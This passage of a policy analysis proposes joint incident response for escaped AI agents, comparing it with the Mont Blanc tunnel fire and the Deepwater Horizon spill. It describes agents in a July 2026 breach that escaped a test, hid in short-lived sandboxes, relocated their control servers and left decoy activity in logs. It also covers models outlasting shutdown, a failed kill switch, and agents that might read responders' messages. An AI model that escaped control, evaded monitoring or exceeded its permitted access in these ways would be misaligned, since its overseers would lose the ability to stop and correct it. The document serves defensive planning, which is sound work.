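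*Rapport d'étape du 13 Avril 1999* (Duffé and Marec, 1999), the interim report of the French investigation, counted only two exercises in 34 years, in 1975 and 1989, though the joint inquiry mentions another in 1973. An exercise meant stopping traffic, so both companies had to agree. The French company was reluctant, and was also in a dispute with the mayor of Chamonix over who should pay for a new fire station. The local prefect, who represents the French state, had asked for a practical exercise as early as 1972. On 15 March 1999, nine days before the fire, the then prefect wrote to the interior ministry for approval and money to hold one that year.

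The tunnel had a permanent supervisory commission with members from both governments. It met once a year, led by a diplomat, and spent most of its time on tolls. Its minutes contain no analysis of any earlier fire, including one in January 1990 about 600 metres from the site of the 1999 fire. Firefighters in 1990 had also faced dense smoke and almost no visibility. The joint inquiry proposed adding a permanent technical committee with the right to enter the tunnel and investigate every safety incident.

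The Mont Blanc Tunnel's two original companies founded a joint operator, TMB-GEIE, in May 2000, according to TMB-GEIE's *Financial data*. It has managed the whole tunnel since 2002. CETU's *Lettre d'information n°3* (2023), a newsletter from the French government's tunnel centre, shows that the original companies, which hold concessions from the French and Italian governments, still commission works on the tunnel. One central control facility now coordinates response units on both sides, according to DW's *The security features of the Mont Blanc Tunnel* (2015).

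The Mont Blanc Tunnel now holds regular safety exercises. TMB-GEIE's *La riapertura al traffico è prevista per venerdì 12 dicembre 2025* (2025) records 104 since 2002, or about four a year. The operator organised 77 of them and the public services 27. The exercises test how the tunnel's own teams work with the French and Italian police, fire and health services. More than 100 people from the two countries took part in the annual exercise in 2024 (TMB-GEIE, 2024).

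The permanent operator made drills easier to hold, because nobody has to persuade two companies to close the tunnel. It is harder to establish whether the operator has also made the tunnel safer. Before the tunnel reopened, the joint inquiry called for stronger smoke extraction and twice as many shelters, and either could save lives under any operator.

### One well on the seabed

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. The rig sank two days later. Oil leaked from its well, about 1,500 metres underwater, for 87 days.

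BP operated the well and led the engineering work under the direction of the US government. Its engineers first tried to close the valves already on the wellhead with underwater robots. They then lowered a steel dome over a leak, but ice-like crystals of gas and water clogged it. They pumped heavy mud into the well, but the oil pushed it back out. On 15 July they stopped the flow with a *capping stack*, a set of valves that fits on top of a damaged well. In September they sealed the well permanently through a second one, drilled to meet it deep underground.

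Much of the delay came from having to design and build equipment during the emergency. Within a week of the capping, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced plans for a shared $1 billion system, which became the Marine Well Containment Company. BP later joined and contributed equipment from its spill response. The company keeps capping stacks and other machinery ready for its members, but the member whose well is leaking remains responsible for the response.

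The oil companies had a strong reason to pay, because the US regulator would no longer approve deepwater drilling unless a company could show it had access to containment equipment. In 2012 the regulator also tested the arrangement by having crews lower a capping stack onto a mock wellhead about 2,100 metres down. The exercise showed that the equipment could reach a well and attach to it. The containment company does not appear to have had to stop a real blowout since, so its performance in an emergency remains unproven.

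Pooling equipment works for oil wells because they are similar enough that one capping stack, with the right adapters, fits many wellheads. AI developers build their own systems for running models, so a tool that halts every agent at one company might do nothing at another.

Only part of the response concerned the well. The oil spread along the coasts of several states, and tens of thousands of people worked to collect it or keep it off the beaches. Their work had no single bottleneck, and the capping stack could not help with oil that had already escaped.

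### What the tunnel and the well supplied

| What responders had | Mont Blanc tunnel | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A known place | A lorry beside a numbered lay-by | A wellhead on the seabed |
| An owner or operator | Two companies, each running half of the tunnel | BP as operator of the well |
| A visible state | Cameras, until smoke blocked the view | Video of the leak, but no agreed flow rate |
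| A fixed set of parties | Two companies and the emergency services of two countries | BP, its contractors and US authorities |
| A way to close it | Gates at both ends | A capping stack |
| A recognisable end | Firefighters put out the fire | Engineers sealed the well |

An escaped AI agent may have no fixed location. Hugging Face described the July 2026 intruders as working through many short-lived computing environments, called sandboxes. Their control system relocated itself and used public services, so blocking a single address would probably have gained defenders little time.

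A model's weights are harder still to locate, because anyone who has the files can copy them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about two weeks someone had posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove them, but it could not recover copies people had already downloaded. When developers release weights openly, they intend people to copy them.

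Responsibility for the tunnel was less clear than the table suggests. The lorry stopped in France, 1.4 kilometres short of the Italian border, but 400 metres inside the half of the tunnel that the Italian company was responsible for. The president of the Aosta Valley, the neighbouring Italian region, did not activate his emergency plan because the fire was in France. Still, there were only two possible operators, and a court was later able to convict ten people and three companies of manslaughter (Perry, 2005, *Judgement day*).

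In an AI incident, one organisation may have trained the model, another may be running the agents, and a third may own the machines. Those machines may be rented through a fourth organisation's account, using a stolen password. On 16 July Hugging Face could not tell whether the intruders were using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly released one. This mattered for containment because a company can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but nobody can withdraw a model that runs on other people's servers.

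Responders can know where a hazard is without knowing its state. Smoke hid the Mont Blanc tunnel fire from the cameras, and the French company misread its records of vehicles entering. That afternoon, neither the authorities nor the fire chiefs knew whether motorists were still inside. In the Gulf, official estimates of the leak rose from 1,000 barrels a day to 62,000.

AI responders can also struggle to work out what happened. Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity in its logs, and commercial secrecy may keep one company from seeing another's logs. The danger can be hard to classify too. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, which leaves responders unsure how serious the situation is.

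Such uncertainty can also weaken cooperation before an incident. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contributed money to avert a climate disaster. When they did not know how much money was needed, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Players in a laboratory are a rough guide to large companies, but the results suggest that cooperation may be harder for AI developers than for oil companies, which knew what they had to contribute and that they could not drill without it.

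The parties at Mont Blanc had known one another for decades and still rarely practised together. A fixed membership makes joint drills possible but does not ensure that they happen. AI developers lack a fixed membership, because an agent may enter the systems of an organisation that nobody thought to invite to a drill. Mengesha points out that no single organisation has authority over all the regulators, laboratories, cloud providers and infrastructure operators that may need to respond.

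AI responders may have a better way to stop the hazard than oil engineers did. If all the agents depend on one company's servers, that company can stop them in minutes once it knows which ones to stop. But no equivalent of the capping stack exists if the model's weights have spread.

AI incidents differ in that they unfold at machine speed, but the tunnel shows that physical emergencies can also develop faster than people can respond. OpenAI's agents averaged nearly three recorded actions a minute, around the clock, for roughly four and a half days. The joint inquiry recommended automating the tunnel's emergency measures as far as possible, because their success depended on prompt action. That advice applies at least as well to AI. A cloud provider could agree in advance to freeze an account automatically when its systems detect certain signs of an escaped agent. This would not require a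 permanent responder, though somebody would have to check for false alarms.

Finally, an AI incident may have no obvious end. Several days after OpenAI stopped the main model behind the July attack, it found another version from the same family. A stolen credential can also go unused for months. Responders therefore have to agree on when to stop. For example, they could end the joint response once they have revoked every known credential and gone 30 days without a new matching indicator.

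### When the responder caused the harm

OpenAI had to help stop an incident that its own agents had caused. BP was in a similar position in 2010. The fines it faced depended partly on how much oil escaped, so it had a reason to prefer low estimates. It later pleaded guilty to obstructing a congressional inquiry into the flow rate.

Outside scientists could challenge BP's figures because they could estimate the flow from video of the oil physically leaving the pipe. They concluded that it was far larger than the official estimate. Researchers who doubt an AI developer's account usually can't check it independently, because the developer holds the model, the logs and the agents' written reasoning. The need for outside access to evidence is therefore greater in AI than it was in the Gulf.

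The agents may also attack the systems that responders rely on. The tunnel fire destroyed cables too, but agents might also read the responders' messages and change their plans. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists which security work would be worth its cost. Studying how an AI system might attack the infrastructure it runs on ranked fifth.

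### Reaching twelve organisations

The two control rooms at Mont Blanc needed one telephone line between them. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of organisations. *n* organisations form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so twelve organisations form 66. If all twelve report to a central hub, they need only 12 links.

Reaching everybody also becomes less likely as the number of organisations grows. If each organisation answers an emergency call 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two organisations will both answer about 90 per cent of the time. All twelve will answer about 54 per cent of the time (0.95^12), so nearly half of all emergencies would begin with at least one organisation missing.

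A hub does not by itself improve the chance of reaching everyone, since it has to call the same twelve organisations. If the hub works 99 per cent of the time, the chance falls slightly, to 53.5 per cent. A second contact at each organisation helps far more. If both contacts answer 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, an organisation is unreachable only once in 400 attempts, and the chance of reaching all twelve rises to about 97 per cent.

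Real failures are seldom independent. On a holiday weekend both contacts may be away, and an attack on one telephone or cloud provider could cut off several companies at once. The calculation also gives every organisation equal weight, but containment may depend on a single one. Even so, the result suggests that companies should try adding a second telephone number before they pay for a permanent office to make the calls.

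The hub has a clearer advantage in matching indicators, the traces that intruders leave. Suppose two of the twelve companies hold traces of the same intruder and neither knows about the other's. If one of them calls the remaining eleven in random order, it needs six calls on average to find the match. With a hub, each company sends its traces once and the hub compares them all. An automated shared database could do some of this without full-time staff, if the companies record their traces in a compatible form and somebody notices the match.

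If the central information hub fails, all twelve organisations lose their connection at once, and an intruder who gets into it may see everything they have shared. The joint inquiry into the Mont Blanc fire recommended a single control room, with a standby room at the other end of the tunnel that staff could activate quickly and would test every year. An AI hub would likewise need a backup on separate infrastructure, and its members should keep one another's direct telephone numbers.

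### Partial bottlenecks in AI

It is easy to exaggerate how much AI development differs from tunnels and wells. Gekker and colleagues note that a small number of private laboratories do most AI development. A few large companies also rent out much of the world's computing power, and advanced AI chips depend on a handful of designers and factories.

The breach of Hugging Face also had a bottleneck. The agents used many outside services, but they depended on models that OpenAI was running. OpenAI could have cut them off before anyone had traced every sandbox and stolen account. The companies lost days because they did not know where the bottleneck was.

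| Partial bottleneck | Where it allows control | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Agents that depend on a model only the developer hosts | Stolen or openly released weights |
| Cloud provider | Agents or copied models on machines it rents out | Other providers and privately owned machines |
| Chip supply | A build-up of computing power over months or years | Incidents on chips already installed |
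| Software package registry | New downloads of a malicious package | Copies already installed, and attacks that need no package |
| Model-hosting site | New downloads of a dangerous model from that site | Existing copies and other sites |
| Shared testing contractor | Tests that it runs for several developers | Developers' own tests and models already in use |

Cloud providers probably have the most useful control after the developers themselves, because they can act within minutes and can also stop copied weights running on their machines. But they first have to identify the right account. If an agent has taken over a hospital's account, freezing the account could also stop the hospital's software. A provider should therefore agree beforehand which functions it can suspend separately. Several providers may also have to act at nearly the same time, or agents with accounts at each will move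 to a provider that hasn't acted yet.

Controls on chip supply work much too slowly to stop an intrusion. They could limit how many copies of a dangerous model somebody can run next year, but they would hardly affect an agent that needs only a few machines. Governments or companies could act faster if manufacturers built chips that accepted a remote shutdown order, but attackers would then have a reason to steal the means of issuing that order.

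The tunnel's gates kept new vehicles out but did nothing for those already inside. Similarly, when a package registry or model-hosting site removes a file, it stops new downloads but leaves existing copies in place. Removing a malicious file is still worthwhile when it has just begun to spread, but removal may have little practical effect for a model that thousands of people have already copied. The site should keep a private copy of a malicious file for investigators and tell previous downloaders, if it knows who they are.

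A testing contractor can be a stronger bottleneck within a narrow field. Irregular, whose work was connected with the breaches that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, tests models for leading laboratories and governments. If a contractor finds a hole in a test environment that it uses for several developers, it can pause all those tests and warn every client. A single operator with clear authority, as at Mont Blanc, seems a good model here. The contractor would need the right to stop a test without waiting for each client's approval.

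Companies can also preserve bottlenecks they would otherwise lose. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked tamper-resistant hardware for protecting weights eighth in importance. If the hardware worked, an intruder could not easily steal a model, and the developer could still switch the model off. The same specialists ranked response playbooks suited to complex AI supply chains third for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which could gain business from some of its recommendations, so the rankings warrant some caution.

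Under a joint procedure for AI incidents, responders should therefore check early whether one organisation can still stop the hazard. If so, they should first find that organisation and get it to act. When model weights have already spread, their task is closer to that of the crews who protected the Gulf coast from oil. They have to warn many organisations, share indicators and help each one defend its own systems, and they may have to continue for months without being able to stop the hazard at its source.

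## Choosing which tasks need permanent staff

Once responders know whether one organisation can still stop the hazard, they have to divide the rest of the work. The companies' own staff should do much of it, because they know their systems best. A standing body is worth paying for only if it does something those staff cannot do, however well they have rehearsed.

### A test for each task

Four questions help to identify such tasks:

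- Does the work have to continue between incidents? Telephone numbers go out of date even when nothing goes wrong.
- Does it require data from rival companies? To find a trace that appears in two companies' logs, somebody has to be able to compare both.
- Does it involve judging a member? A company cannot grade its own decisions impartially, and its competitors may have reasons to be harsh.
- Does it have to bind the unwilling? Responders may need to stop a company that refuses to cooperate or never signed the procedure.

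If every answer is no, the organisations can rely on pre-agreed procedures and drills. Any yes is a reason to consider permanent staff, but the requirements depend on the task. Work between incidents takes someone's time, perhaps only a day a week. Comparing rivals' data requires a custodian whom both companies trust. Anyone who judges a member organisation must be independent of it. Compelling an unwilling organisation or person to comply requires legal power, and an industry association would not gain the right to freeze a customer's account by hiring ten analysts.

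| Task | Continues between incidents | Needs rivals' data | Judges a member | Binds the unwilling | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep contacts and procedures current | Yes | No | No | No | Small secretariat |
| Organise drills and chase corrections | Yes | Some | Mildly | No | Small secretariat |
| Detect escaped agents | Yes, inside each company | No | No | No | Each company's own monitoring staff |
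| Reach the right person and agree on a lead | No | No | No | No | Procedure and drills |
| Match indicators | Yes | Yes | No | No | Shared database and an analyst |
| Stop agents and freeze accounts | No | No | No | Only if a company refuses | Procedure and drills, with legal power in reserve |
| Revoke credentials | No | No | No | Rarely | Procedure and drills |
| Preserve evidence | No | No | No | Only if a company refuses | Procedure and drills, with legal power in reserve |
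| Take reports from outsiders and warn them | Yes | Some | No | No | Public desk with a few staff |
| Inform governments and the public | No | No | No | Only where the law requires a report | Procedure with deadlines |
| Investigate afterwards | Yes, to follow up | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a company withholds records | Independent body that can demand records |

Detection and containment need skilled people at all hours, but they have to work inside the companies. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of the month's news, describes an incident on 20 September in which an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A duty officer at an outside body could not have done the engineers' work, though they could have telephoned them.

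Chasing corrections involves judging members, if only mildly. A secretary who reports that a cloud provider is three months late with a correction is criticising a member that helps to pay the secretary's salary. Sending every member the same list of overdue items would make this less awkward, since the dates would show who is late without any comment from the secretary.

Matching indicators is the task that best justifies a permanent analyst, provided there are enough indicators to match. Fladgate, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Most of these may be minor and confined to one company. But if there were 20,000 and one in a thousand involved another organisation, there would be 20 shared incidents, enough to give an analyst regular practice.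 The companies could count the shared incidents before deciding whether to hire.

The test does not account for how long a task lasts. The volunteers who fought the Conficker worm wore themselves out, although their work had a clear method and needed no legal power. Organisations should therefore set aside money for temporary staff even for tasks that, according to the table, need only a procedure.

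A body with permanent staff may also have nobody to answer the telephone at night. A year has 8,760 hours, and an employee works perhaps 1,700 of them after holidays and training, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least five people. A body with two employees would have to put them on call at home or pass night calls to its members' duty desks. So it is worth asking of any existing or proposed arrangement who answers at night and what that person may see and order.

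### Channels for exchanging warnings

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 already lets rivals exchange sensitive information between incidents. The Forum spent about a year defining the agreement's scope with its members' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum said it had established the sharing function for advanced cyber threats and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

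The agreement's categories fit the July breach badly. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines threats as those aimed at gaining unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulating them, and its examples include technical indicators, but in July the models carried out the attack. OpenAI could have reported their behaviour as a "capability of concern", a category that includes offensive cyberattacks and autonomy, but a description of a model's capabilities might not include details such as the name of a server. The members could close this gap by adding attacks by their own models to the definition of a threat.

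The Forum's staff see only what members choose to send and cannot order anyone to act. The Forum could still take on some secretarial work quickly because it already has the large developers' trust. It would have to admit hosting platforms and cloud customers to the response procedure, though not necessarily to its more sensitive exchanges.

The US government has been planning a broader channel, an ISAC for AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the White House's cyber office. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AI companies would probably use it to exchange information about threats such as autonomous malware and to brief the government, which could then alert other businesses. Nick Andersen,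 a senior official at CISA, said that a draft memo was circulating among the agencies but that there was no timeline. The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened by early December 2026.

CISA's position makes the delay harder to judge. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent, and it was still missing a month later. Experts told Geller (2026), for *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. An ISAC could start without CISA, but it would have to rebuild many of the relationships with those operators.

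In July 2026 the White House (2026) launched GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws. It uses the government's existing powers and resources, and CISA is among the agencies involved. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists its three tasks under the president's order: coordinating scans for flaws, finding and confirming them, and setting priorities for repairs. GOLD EAGLE's coordination group includes developers of open-source AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

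This clearinghouse could help with part of an incident like July's by getting a flaw such as the one in Artifactory repaired sooner at every company that runs the software. But the repair would not show where agents went if they had already escaped. GOLD EAGLE does show that officials can set up a narrow channel quickly when they use existing powers, as Truby and Easterly recommend. The president signed the order in June, and the clearinghouse launched by mid-July.

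### An exchange for AI incidents

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the proposal closest to what the July responders lacked. A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an organisation with more than 100 members, drafted it in August 2026. Hugging Face, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat helped the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, write it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the exchange would collect incident reports in confidence, pass information to affected organisations, look for common causes and publish recommendations.

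Members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. The 30-day deadline allows for security, legal and investigative constraints. We can roughly check whether these periods are short enough against the dates from July, assuming that each period starts when a company detects the problem and that OpenAI and Hugging Face were both members.

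| Event | Deadline under the draft | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert, Saturday 27 June | Report to the exchange by Thursday 2 July | OpenAI let the test continue |
| OpenAI's security incident, Sunday 5 July | Report to the exchange by Thursday 9 July | OpenAI told the software supplier about the flaw on 6 July |
| Hugging Face's detection, around Monday 13 July | Notice to customers by Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
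| Hugging Face's detection, around Monday 13 July | Report to the exchange by Friday 17 July | The companies matched their indicators on 20 July |
| Match between the companies, Monday 20 July | Preliminary report by 19 August | OpenAI published a short statement on 21 July and its technical report on 26 August |

On these assumptions, an analyst at the exchange could have found OpenAI's server name in both companies' reports on 17 July, three days before the actual match. That would have required OpenAI to treat its June alert or the July outage as a reportable incident, and Hugging Face to have already noticed the name. The exchange would hardly have helped to stop the intrusion, because four business days is longer than the agents spent stealing from Hugging Face.

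The draft could separate indicators from reports. Members could send indicators within hours, as under a joint procedure, and use the four days to explain what happened. Software could compare the indicators overnight and wake an analyst only when it found a match, so the exchange would need fewer than five people to cover nights.

The Linux Foundation promises that no single vendor would control the exchange, and members would report incidents involving both commercial and open-source systems. But OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the alliance. The draft also relies on members to do what is expected of them, and it is unclear what would happen to one that reported late.

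### Bodies that would set standards

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. Industry would provide most of the money, because the organisation would need excellent engineers and a lot of computing power. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that his model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair. He intends to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

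OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body of this kind (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Nine days later, The Information cited people familiar with the plan as saying that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December, no company appears to have confirmed a launch.

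The companies originally wanted federal oversight. Li Jia, in a Chinese-language summary of The Information's report, writes that the White House drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Business Today reports that Sam Altman had similarly told OpenAI's staff that the industry would have to create the body without relying on the government to lead.

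Li lists four jobs for the authority: supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specifying how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certifying auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members doubted it had enough resources.

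All four jobs meet the test for permanent staff, because they continue between incidents and most involve judging a member. The rules on incident reports could be especially useful to responders if they included a common format for indicators. But this format doesn't require a testing laboratory, and companies that want it for incident response could agree on it sooner.

FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the business, and US law requires most brokerage firms to join. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the planned AI authority's enforcement powers are unsettled. Without legal backing, the authority would need another organisation to make membership worthwhile, as the nuclear industry's insurer does for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Cloud providers could do this by requiring a certificate before they rent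 out very large numbers of machines.

The people being considered to lead the authority show how small the field is. Li names Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, as possible scientific advisers, though some of the candidates had not been approached. METR has already investigated OpenAI's agents. If the authority had to review a breach at OpenAI, either adviser might have to withdraw, and the authority would need a substitute who knew as much.

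### What governments have arranged

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House that deals mainly with controls inside each company. At a meeting in December, they agreed that by 31 December each company would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will check that its models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report, gives the full list of commitments.

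These controls might have stopped the July breach at its source. An auditor reading the records of the 27 June alert could have questioned the decision to let the test continue, though probably not within the two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. None of the published dates concerns contact between companies. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers, have not signed the accord, so it also leaves out companies that may have to freeze accounts.

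On 12 November the vice-chair of the president's task force, Emil Michael, described progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which gives companies some of that protection, was due to expire again in December.

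The US-China hotline for AI incidents, which US officials announced before the September summit, has the narrowest function. Each government can use it to pass on a warning or ask whether an attack came from the other country's laboratories, and each decides what to reveal. The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if a swarm of agents hit both countries. It would do little for a hosting company that needs a developer to stop its agents, unless officials on one side already had that developer's on-call number.

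In Britain, executives from six large AI and technology companies attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. Under the principles, developers and those who deploy their systems would share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles do not provide an organisation that responders could call, and The National notes that they are not designed to shape future regulation.

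After OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, the Australian government announced on 10 November that it would legislate for mandatory protections. Developers of the most advanced models would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, allow independent evaluation and maintain security controls, or face significant penalties. A proposed regulator would enforce the rules, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government has not yet published a draft law, a starting date or the thresholds for coverage, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

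The table summarises the position in early December 2026. "Unclear" means that public accounts do not settle the point.

| Arrangement | Status | Who answers at night | What its staff may see | What they may order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Working since 2025 | Unclear | What members choose to share | Nothing |
| AI-ISAC | Planned | Undecided | Warnings from companies and agencies | Probably nothing |
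| GOLD EAGLE | Launched in July 2026 | Unclear | Software flaws that participants find or report | Nothing clear beyond priorities for voluntary repairs |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Draft | Undecided | Members' incident reports | Probably nothing |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | Undecided | Possibly test results and audits | Undecided |
| White House accord | Signed, with controls due by January 2027 | Each company's own staff | An auditor sees the company's safety monitoring | Nothing that the law enforces |
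| US–China incident line | Announced | Unclear | What each government passes on | Nothing |
| Australian regulator | Proposed | Undecided | Incident notifications and evaluations | Compliance, backed by penalties |

### The case for a dedicated organisation

In their July 2026 agenda, *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues make the fullest case for permanent arrangements. They argue that laboratories face threats from foreign states that no single company can handle. Attackers may also use AI against power grids or banks, where the laboratories have few contacts. Gekker and colleagues therefore call for coordinated response playbooks and for dedicated channels through which laboratories, industry and government would share information about threats, incident reports and lessons.

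The paper's experts ranked such sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. They ranked playbooks third in cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities. On that evidence, the experts saw playbooks as a cheap improvement and the sharing system as more valuable but less cost-effective. This is consistent with starting on the playbooks while the organisations negotiate over the system.

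Someone has to operate a channel between incidents, even if it isn't a separate organisation, and its operators would see data from rival companies, so it meets two of the conditions for permanent staff. Gekker and colleagues also want governments to share classified intelligence with laboratories. Officials usually take months to vet people for such access, so the recipients must be in place long before an emergency. Each laboratory could have a few of its own employees vetted, but a shared team could compare a classified warning with several companies' records.

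Some of the paper's authors could profit from its advice, so RAND, a research institute where several of the authors work, asked reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome to check whether the method favoured those authors. This is a reasonable safeguard against slanted recommendations. The review cannot show whether a permanent channel would shorten a real response, because nobody has compared one with a well-maintained contact list.

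### Objections

One objection is that testing models is a different job from responding to incidents. Testers spend weeks looking for dangerous abilities, whereas responders have to find a server's owner in an hour. The July breach and those that Anthropic and Meta disclosed all began during tests. A new testing body would run the same kind of test, so it would need to be part of the joint procedure itself. Its staff could still explain to responders how a model tends to behave, as long as they were not also expected to run the response.

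Large members may also write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accuses the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who gets to write them, according to CNA. Elon Musk proposes instead that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, Fladgate reports. This would stop the big companies from acting as a bloc, but it would also let one laboratory delay a rival's product.

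The objection applies much more strongly to setting standards than to responding to incidents. A certificate for new models can keep competitors out of the market, whereas a list of on-call phone numbers becomes more useful with every company that joins. A response body could reduce the remaining risk by excluding certification from its mandate and reserving half its board seats for hosting platforms, cloud providers and organisations that have suffered breaches.

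Small developers may stay outside anyway, and so may *open-weight* developers, whose models anyone can download. Li reports that Meta and many open-source developers would not be in the standards authority's first round of assessments, and some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry. The same division affects warnings, because OpenAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and Hugging Face to the Open Secure AI Alliance. Even if the Forum and the proposed exchange had both worked perfectly in July, OpenAI might have reported its server name to one while Hugging Face reported its own to the other.

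The simplest remedy is to connect the Forum and the exchange. They could pass each other fingerprints of indicators without revealing which member supplied them, and put the members in touch only after a match. They would need to agree on one format and on who calls whom. Small companies could take part for free, since their warnings may be as useful as those from large companies.

Connecting channels becomes harder as more of them appear. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Andersen wanted the AI-ISAC to be good enough that the industry would not feel it had to create a separate group. The industry has since drafted its own exchange, while the AI-ISAC remains a plan. Nearly 50 companies in six industries have also joined an expanded Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which now focuses more on threats from AI, according to T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*. Each group has a sensible purpose,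 but a developer that had to notify six of them, at 20 minutes each, would spend two hours on notices while its agents were still running.

A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that founding such bodies does not necessarily solve the underlying problem, and that companies and officials sometimes create them in response to public concern. Anyone proposing a new body should therefore have to name the task it would take over and who does that task now. If nobody does it and it meets none of the four conditions, the organisations could start with a procedure.

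### A secretariat or a body with powers

A small secretariat would be responsible for the contact list, the drills and the corrections. The table gives a rough estimate of the work for twelve organisations that each list two contacts and hold two drills a year. The times are assumptions, chosen to be fairly generous.

| Work | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Test every contact once a month | 24 contacts × 12 months × 10 minutes | 48 |
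| Prepare, run and write up two drills | 2 drills × 240 hours | 480 |
| Chase 20 open corrections once a month | 20 corrections × 12 months × 30 minutes | 120 |
| Review the procedure and hold meetings | | 100 |
| Total | | 748 |

This comes to less than half of one full-time job. Two part-time employees would be safer than one, because a single secretary's illness or resignation could stop the work. The total excludes night cover and technical analysis, which would cost several times as much. Organisations can therefore pay for the secretariat without committing to a round-the-clock office, and send night calls straight to the members' own duty desks.

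The secretariat's main weakness would be that members could ignore it. It could report overdue corrections to the other members and then to the chief executives. It could also use the White House accord, under which each signatory is supposed to have an external auditor and a board committee by the end of January 2027. Sending them the list of overdue corrections would take little effort, and directors would then have to explain why they had left a known fault alone. This would work only for signatories, and only if their auditors were willing to look beyond the accord's requirements.

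Unlike a secretariat, a body with legal powers could demand the records of a decision that a developer would rather not discuss, order a cloud provider to freeze an account, or fine a company that concealed a breach. Some evidence suggests that voluntary disclosure falls short. According to CNA, AI companies often disclosed the breakouts of 2026 weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Senator Bernie Sanders argues for binding international rules because he thinks the stakes are too high for voluntary standards.

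A regulator with legal power but no technical judgement might have changed little in July. If a law had required OpenAI to report its alert of 27 June within a day, a regulator could have ordered the company to stop the test. But OpenAI's own responders had advised against stopping it. To decide otherwise, a regulator's duty officer reading a short notice on a Sunday would have needed either more expertise than those responders had or a rule that made pausing the default, like the one OpenAI later adopted. A regulator could make such a rule binding on every developer without employing anyone to decide at night.

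Emergency orders need more care than testing rules. If a regulator wrongly freezes an account, it may cut off a hospital or a bank, but if it waits for a full hearing, the agents may have moved on. One compromise is to let a duty officer issue an order that expires after 24 hours unless a senior official or a judge renews it. The body would then need technical staff, lawyers and somebody to hear appeals, all on call. It still could not easily reach machines abroad. Australia's regulator, for example, could penalise a developer that operates in the country but would need help from foreign authorities to stop a server elsewhere.

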